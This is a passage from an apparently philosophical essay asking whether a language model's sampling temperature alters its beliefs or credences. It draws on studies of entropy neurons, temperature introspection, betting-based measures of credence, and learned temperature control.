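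The entropy neurons seem to help the model hedge. When a text contains a repeated sequence, the model becomes confident that the repetition will continue, and these neurons reduce that confidence, which limits the loss if the repetition breaks off. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move each token's probability towards its overall frequency in text. Raising the temperature can't do this, because it moves every token towards the same probability.

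Entropy neurons are inside the network but needn't change what it believes, and the same is true of a correction that an engineer builds into the last layer. A user could largely cancel the neurons' effect on a given token by choosing the right temperature.

Entropy neurons, however, respond to the text, and training shaped them to improve the model's predictions. Their activity can therefore carry information about how uncertain the model should be, which a user's fixed temperature setting can't. This makes their adjustment part of the model's estimate of the next token, which the user's setting then rescales.

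Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why post-trained models are often overconfident. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons in base and post-trained models, and concluded that the difference in confidence must come from elsewhere.

### Can a model tell what its temperature is?

A model has no direct access to its temperature setting, but the text it has already generated is part of its input. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH".

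Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal form of introspection. They define a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause it. Here the temperature affected the sentence, which then affected the judgement. They offered the examples to clarify the concept and didn't measure how often Gemini was right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested whether models can report their own temperature. They asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They did no better than chance at telling low settings from high ones,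 and each model judged its own temperature no better than other models judged it.

Song and colleagues also object to the definition of introspection. They think introspection should give a system more reliable information about itself than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. If someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, the person can correctly report a fever, but reading a thermometer isn't introspection.

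Outsiders can estimate a text's temperature without access to the writer's internal states. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, does this by finding the temperature at which a given model would have been most likely to produce the text. The method also works on human writing, even though it has no sampling temperature. Relative to Qwen3-14B, most of the collections he tested had estimated temperatures close to 1, with jokes at 1.1 and Python code at 0.9. The estimate measures how predictable a text is to a particular model.

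None of this rules out that temperature changes a model's beliefs. People can become more confident after a drink without knowing that the drink is the cause, and a model's credence might likewise change without the model being able to identify the setting. Asking the model how sure it is about the film would be a better test than asking what its temperature is.

### Typical answers and spread

If temperature only affects how tokens are sampled, it should change how much a model's answers to a fixed question vary but not which answer is most common, at least when each answer is a single token. Experiments that vary the temperature often report an average that doesn't separate a change in variation from a change in the most common answer.

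*Do Language Models Mix?* makes it possible to separate them. Three open-weight models played a game in which each of two players picks one of two actions. One player, Row, wants the choices to match, and the other wants them to differ. Row's best unpredictable strategy is to choose Top half the time, even when the prize for matching on Top is very large. The models answered with a single letter, and the study used 216 versions of the prompt, which varied the role, the prizes, the letters and their order. The table compares the lowest temperature with the highest at which at least 95% of replies were valid:

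| Model | Temperature | Average share of the less common action | Versions with at least 95% on one action | Share of Top with the largest prize multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 to 1.25 | 9.3% to 31.4% | 122 to 2 | 76.7% to 65.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.25 to 1.5 | 1.5% to 6.9% | 201 to 152 | 97.2% to 96.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.25 to 1 | 18.4% to 36.1% | 75 to 0 | 60.0% to 55.4% |

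Answers to the same prompt clearly became more varied. That alone is enough to produce a fall like the one in the last column, so the fall doesn't show that Qwen came to like Top less. Suppose a model always chooses Top on three versions of a prompt and never on a fourth, so that Top's share is 75%. If a higher temperature makes the model choose its favourite only 80% of the time on each version, Top's share falls to 65%, even though the model's favourite on each version is the same.

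The direction of the change supports the same conclusion. Higher temperatures moved the rate of each choice towards 50%, whether or not this was a good strategy. When Gemma played the other role against the largest prize multiplier, it should have chosen Left 12.5% of the time. Raising the temperature increased its rate from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the target. A player who had reconsidered the opponent would have had no reason to choose Left more often.

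In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) asked 14 models, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, whether the conclusions of 160 short arguments followed from their premises. Temperature had no significant effect on accuracy. But above T = 0, they took a majority vote over up to ten replies, which removes most of the variation that temperature adds. The result suggests that the models' typical answers stayed much the same, but it doesn't show that single replies were equally reliable.

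The same experiment measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible. A biased reasoner might accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow. The models were on average 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted. Poddar and colleagues combined the results from all three temperatures to get this figure, so we can't tell from it whether temperature affects the bias.

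Accuracy on harder problems can depend strongly on temperature. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, gave four models questions about programming, mathematics and what characters in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question followed one of two patterns. If the model was right at T = 0, its success rate fell from 1 as the temperature rose. If it was wrong, its success rate rose from 0 to a single peak and then fell.

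The second pattern might look like a model discovering the right answer at a higher temperature, but fixed logits can produce it too. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.70 and the right one 0.29, and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 10,000 irrelevant tokens:

| Temperature | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.29 |
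| 1.1 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 |

As the temperature rises, the right answer becomes more likely until irrelevant tokens take probability from it, but the wrong answer is always more likely than the right one. Real solutions to programming and maths problems are much longer, so a different draw can also lead the model to a better line of reasoning, as in the example with lines A and B. The success rates that Orly and colleagues report can't separate these two effects. Researchers could separate them by saving the reasoning written at each temperature and having the model answer from each saved text at T = 1. Any remaining difference in accuracy would have to come from the reasoning.

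## Is temperature part of the believer or part of how it is used?

Work on language models usually treats temperature as part of how a model is used. According to *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026), for example, temperature "does not change what the model knows" and only affects how widely the software explores the model's probabilities. That is right if knowledge is whatever the network encodes, because temperature changes nothing inside the network while the text stays the same. But some philosophers define belief by behavior, and changing the temperature changes how a chatbot behaves. So the answer depends on what a belief is, and on whether the believer is the network alone or the network together with its sampler.

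### What the theories of belief imply

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders the main theories of belief by how much they demand of a believer's internal structure. The most demanding is representationalism, defended by philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) write that, on this view, a system believes that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* only if it has an internal state that represents this and plays the right causal role. They suggest that a language model's lasting representations would be in its weights, and its momentary ones in the activity that a prompt produces. For a given text, temperature changes neither, so a representationalist should say that it does not change what the model believes.

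The "right causal role" condition makes this verdict somewhat harder to defend. At T = 100, a model choosing between two answers would say Yes about 50.3% of the time, instead of 80% at T = 1, so its internal state would have almost no effect on its answer. A representationalist can reply that a paralysed person still has beliefs, although they can't act on them. But it is harder to explain why the state is a credence of 0.80 rather than 0.94. If that depends on how strongly the state influences action, representationalists need an account of action too.

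On Robert Stalnaker's dispositionalist account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief and your other beliefs were true. For example, someone who wants to win a film quiz and believes that Fincher directed *Fight Club* is disposed to answer "Fincher". Interpretationists, including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour.

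On these theories, the answer seems to depend on what we count as the believer. The network is disposed to produce the same logits for the same text at every temperature, while the network and sampler together are disposed to say Yes 80% of the time at T = 1 and 94% of the time at T = 0.5. If a credence is how often a system acts as though a proposition were true, lowering the temperature raises the combined system's credence but not the network's.

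### The network, the chatbot or the conversation

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) accepts that the network on its own encodes knowledge, but he finds it misleading to attribute beliefs to something "completely passive", because the concept of belief is tied to behaviour. Behaviour begins only when software repeatedly samples from the network's output. His earlier *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) also distinguishes the network from the whole dialogue system, and allows that the idea of the whole system having beliefs at least makes sense. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar distinction, asking about representation in the model and about action in the chatbot.

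A system might need a temperature to have beliefs, even if the temperature doesn't help determine what those beliefs are. So the fact that a sampler needs some temperature may not make temperature part of the believer. Similarly, people need muscles to act, but getting stronger doesn't change what they believe about films.

Shanahan's standard for belief supports this distinction. He thinks a simple chatbot lacks beliefs in the full sense because it can't check whether a pot is full of water and then adjust what it says. A robot with a camera comes closer. If the robot looks into the pot and finds it empty, the logit for "empty" should rise relative to the logit for "full", which makes "empty" more likely at any temperature. The logits therefore respond to what the robot sees, as a belief should, while the temperature stays where the user set it.

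The believer could also be the network together with a particular text. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about each case five times, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in a model's estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether each session with a model creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. If so, temperature affects which agents exist, because it affects which texts the model writes. It still wouldn't change the network's state once a session's text is fixed.

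### Separating credence from noise

Economists often define credences by choices. Keeling and Street explain that, on this behaviourist reading, a credence is a quantity an observer infers from someone's preferences, and it needn't correspond to anything in the person's head. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proposed measuring degrees of belief by the bets people will accept. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treats subjective probability as a condition of consistency on people who act to maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

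An agent that consistently maximises its expected gain, and gains equally from either right answer, will say Yes every time if it thinks Yes is more likely. A model that says Yes 80% of the time isn't consistent in this sense, so an account of its beliefs has to allow for noise.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, define a broad class of "near-rational" agents whose choices are partly random. Such an agent chooses the probabilities of its actions to maximise expected utility minus a cost, which in the simplest case is lower when the choices are more spread out. If $U_a$ is the expected utility of action a, $q_a$ is the probability of choosing it, and τ sets the size of the cost, the agent maximises

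$$\sum_a q_a U_a - \tau\sum_a q_a\ln q_a \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q_a=\frac{e^{U_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{U_b/\tau}}$$

This is the softmax formula with expected utilities in place of logits. The agent's credences and values determine $U_a$, while τ measures the noise in its choices.

Suppose an agent gains r for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and has a credence of c that Fincher directed the film. The expected utility is cr for Yes and (1 − c)r for No, so the log-odds of saying Yes are r(2c − 1)/τ. An agent that says Yes 80% of the time can reach 94% in several ways:

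| Agent | Credence c | Gain r | Noise τ | Says Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 3.47 | 1 | 80% |
| Less noise | 0.70 | 3.47 | 0.5 | 94% |
| More to gain | 0.70 | 6.93 | 1 | 94% |
| Higher credence | 0.90 | 3.47 | 1 | 94% |

Someone who sees only the answers to this question can't tell which of these changes took place.

The same problem arises in studies of consumers. Hess and Train (2017) point out in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that utility has no units, so multiplying someone's utilities and noise by the same number doesn't change their choices. If buyers who respond strongly to rebates also respond strongly to cheap loans, they may care more about both offers, or their choices may just be less noisy. Researchers can remove part of the ambiguity by adopting a convention. For instance, *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights that describe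 a person's values to add up to 1, which fixes the noise level.

A language model's probabilities depend only on the ratio of the logits to the temperature. A gap of 1.386 between the logits for Yes and No at T = 1 gives Yes the same 80% probability as a gap of 2.772 at T = 2, so we can't infer from the answers alone which combination produced them. We can look up the temperature setting, but we still can't determine from the ratio which part of it to call belief, because the scale of the logits is as arbitrary as the scale of utility.

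### What a series of bets would add

We can learn more by asking for several kinds of decision about the same fact. Smolin and Wilder put 16 prompts to nine models about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which was screening patients for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision. In one set of decisions, the model had to act only if the probability exceeded a stated threshold. They then tested whether a single hidden credence could explain the answers. If c is the credence and t is the threshold, one of their formulas for the log-odds of acting is

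$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})}=\alpha+\beta\left(\ln\frac{c}{1-c}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right)$$

α is the model's general readiness to act, and β is how sharply it switches from declining to acting as the threshold falls. Changing the temperature divides α and β by the same number, so the threshold at which the model acts half the time stays the same.

Suppose that a model's credence is 0.80, α is 0 and β is 2, and that we offer it bets on Fincher with different thresholds. The last column shows what would happen at T = 1 if the credence had really risen to 0.94:

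| Confidence the bet requires | Accepts at T = 1 | Accepts at T = 0.5 | Accepts with a credence of 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 0.90 | 16% | 4% | 76% |

Halving the temperature makes the model switch more sharply between accepting and declining bets, but it still switches at 0.80. A higher credence would make it accept bets it used to decline. For one-token replies with only two options, this result is guaranteed, because temperature can't move a probability from one side of 50% to the other.

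An interpretationist should therefore attribute the same credence to the model at both temperatures and explain the difference in its answers as noise. This explanation is simpler because it changes only one number, whereas the alternative changes the model's credences about films, cities and everything else at once. Ramsey's betting test gives the same result if we count the bets that the model accepts more often than not. Both tests apply to the network and sampler together, so including the sampler in the believer doesn't by itself make temperature part of the belief. It does so only on the cruder view that a credence is just the frequency of an answer.

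The method works only if the model's decisions fit a single credence. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, the most capable models came close. When the researchers inferred a credence from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others, it ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Yamin and colleagues found that models' medical decisions contained information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out, though the strongest models' decisions contained only a little of it.

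Weaker models often required more confidence before acting when the prompt described the decision as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent, so their switching points may partly reflect an attitude to betting. Smolin and Wilder ran all their tests at T = 1. If a model reasons before it decides, changing the temperature could change its reasoning and so move the switching point.

### Crossing the threshold for full belief

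Suppose that full belief means a credence above 0.9, and that the rescaled probabilities are credences. If a model gives Yes a probability of 0.80 at T = 1, lowering the temperature below 0.63 would make it fully believe that Fincher directed the film. At T = 0.018, it would fully believe an answer that had a probability of 0.51 at T = 1. Raising the temperature above 2.09 would end its full belief in an answer that had a probability of 0.99 at T = 1. A user could therefore add or remove thousands of full beliefs without giving the model any information or changing its favoured answer to any question.

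If fully believing an answer means favouring it over its rivals, then full belief doesn't depend on temperature for single-token answers. But this definition is rather undemanding, since a model that gives Yes a probability of 0.51 would count as believing it. The threshold definition makes full belief depend on temperature only if we also assume that the output probabilities are credences.

The bets are a reason to be wary of that assumption. A model whose credence had risen from 0.80 to 0.94 would have crossed the threshold for full belief, and it would usually accept a bet that requires 90% confidence. But lowering the temperature makes the model decline this bet more often, 96% of the time rather than 84%. At T = 0, it would always answer Yes about Fincher, as if it were certain, but it would decline every bet that requires more than 80% confidence.

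### Moving the temperature into the weights

The division between the model and its setting seems clear until an engineer moves the setting into the model. The last layer turns its input h into the logits z = Wh + b, where W stands for its weights and b for its added constants, or biases. Dividing both W and b by T gives

$$\frac{W}{T}\,h+\frac{b}{T}=\frac{Wh+b}{T}=\frac{z}{T}$$

The altered network at a setting of 1 therefore has the same output probabilities as the original at T. For T = 0.5, the engineer doubles the weights and biases, and the new network says Yes 94% of the time at a setting of 1. The match holds for every text and for long responses too, because deployed systems apply the temperature at each token. (Some networks also use the last layer's weights to read tokens in, so the engineer would first have to give the last layer its own copy.)

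Keeling and Street argue that credences are in the weights, while temperature comes from the user. But doubling the output-layer weights has the same effect on the model's probabilities as setting the temperature to 0.5. If changing the temperature doesn't change the model's beliefs, it is unclear whether doubling those weights does.

One argument that temperature edits belief starts with a change to the weights. If ordinary training raised the frequency of Yes from 80% to 94%, we might say that the model had become more confident. Doubling the last layer has the same effect on this answer, and the doubled network behaves exactly as the original does at T = 0.5. It would be odd if two systems that behaved identically had different beliefs merely because one had the factor of two in its weights and the other had it in its temperature setting. So if changing the weights edits belief, changing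 the temperature does too.

Someone who thinks the belief stays fixed can accept that the two changes must be treated alike, and reply that neither alters belief. Weights encode much besides beliefs, such as grammar and how long replies should be. Doubling the last layer leaves every earlier calculation unchanged. The same evidence reverses the favoured answer in both the original and the doubled network, and both switch at the same point in the series of bets. I find this reply more convincing, because the argument from identical behaviour shows only that the two changes should be treated alike, while the bets give a reason to think that neither alters belief.

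Keeling and Street could also keep their preference for the temperature used in training by adjusting it for the engineer's doubling. In the doubled network, a temperature of 2 restores the probabilities that training shaped. But this adjustment makes a network's credences depend on its history. If another network reached exactly the same doubled weights through ordinary training at T = 1, the rule would give it a credence of 0.94 and the engineer's network a credence of 0.80, even though the two networks are identical.

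Some theories allow two networks to have different beliefs even if they would behave identically in every situation. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss teleosemantic theories, on which what a state represents depends on the process that selected it, such as evolution or training. Interpretationists can't accept such a difference, because they attribute beliefs based on behavior.

The answer cannot depend simply on how deep inside the network the adjustment occurs. Entropy neurons, which make a network's predictions more or less spread out, act just before the logits, but unlike the sampling temperature an engineer sets, they respond to the text. A temperature that is the same for every question carries no information about any of them, so it is hard to see how it could be part of a belief about one, though an adjustment that varies with the text might be.

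### Models that choose their own temperature

Some systems now vary the temperature automatically. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes methods that choose a temperature for each prompt, or adjust it at each token according to the entropy of the model's predictions. In other systems, the model learns to set the temperature from its own internal activity.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, attached two small networks to a language model and kept the model's own weights frozen. At each token, the small networks read the model's last hidden state and predict a temperature and a top-p threshold. They trained these networks on solutions to maths problems, using a log loss on the next token. On four sets of competition problems, the average score of Llama-Nemotron-8B rose from 42.6% at T = 1 to 46.1% with the added networks.

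Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, used reinforcement learning instead. A small network uses the hidden state to determine whether to change the temperature and, if so, to what value. The researchers trained this network and the language model alternately, rewarding both for correct answers. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 40.9% across six maths benchmarks, compared with 38.5% when trained at a fixed temperature of 1 and 39.6% at 1.2. The system learned to use higher temperatures for uncertain stretches of reasoning and lower ones for arithmetic, recalling facts and giving final answers.

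In both systems, the temperature comes from trained weights and depends on the text, so Keeling and Street's objection to a setting chosen by the user does not apply. But a temperature can belong to the model without being part of its beliefs. Whether it is part of them depends largely on what the training rewarded.

Log loss is lowest on average when probabilities are accurate, so the predicted temperature should rise when the hidden state indicates that the model's favoured token is likely to be wrong. There is therefore a good case for counting Wang and colleagues' temperature as part of the system's estimate of the next token, like the adjustment by entropy neurons. The case isn't perfect, because they ignored many of the easy tokens during training and gave different weights to others, so the temperatures don't simply minimise ordinary log loss. An estimate of the next token also isn't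 necessarily a credence about a film or a maths problem.

In Zhou and colleagues' work, temperature looks more like a policy for taking chances. A higher temperature can help a model find the right answer by letting it try an unlikely line of reasoning, while a lower one helps with arithmetic by reducing random slips, however sure the model is of the result. People can also consider an unlikely idea while brainstorming without becoming more confident in it.

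Temperature can also change with what users want. Wang and colleagues further trained one version of their system to follow requests about variety. Its average temperature rose from 0.72 to 0.82 when a user asked for more diverse answers, and fell to 0.61 when a user asked for less diverse ones. A request for variety is not evidence about who directed *Fight Club*, so if it makes the model name Fincher less often, that is a poor reason to say the model has become less sure.
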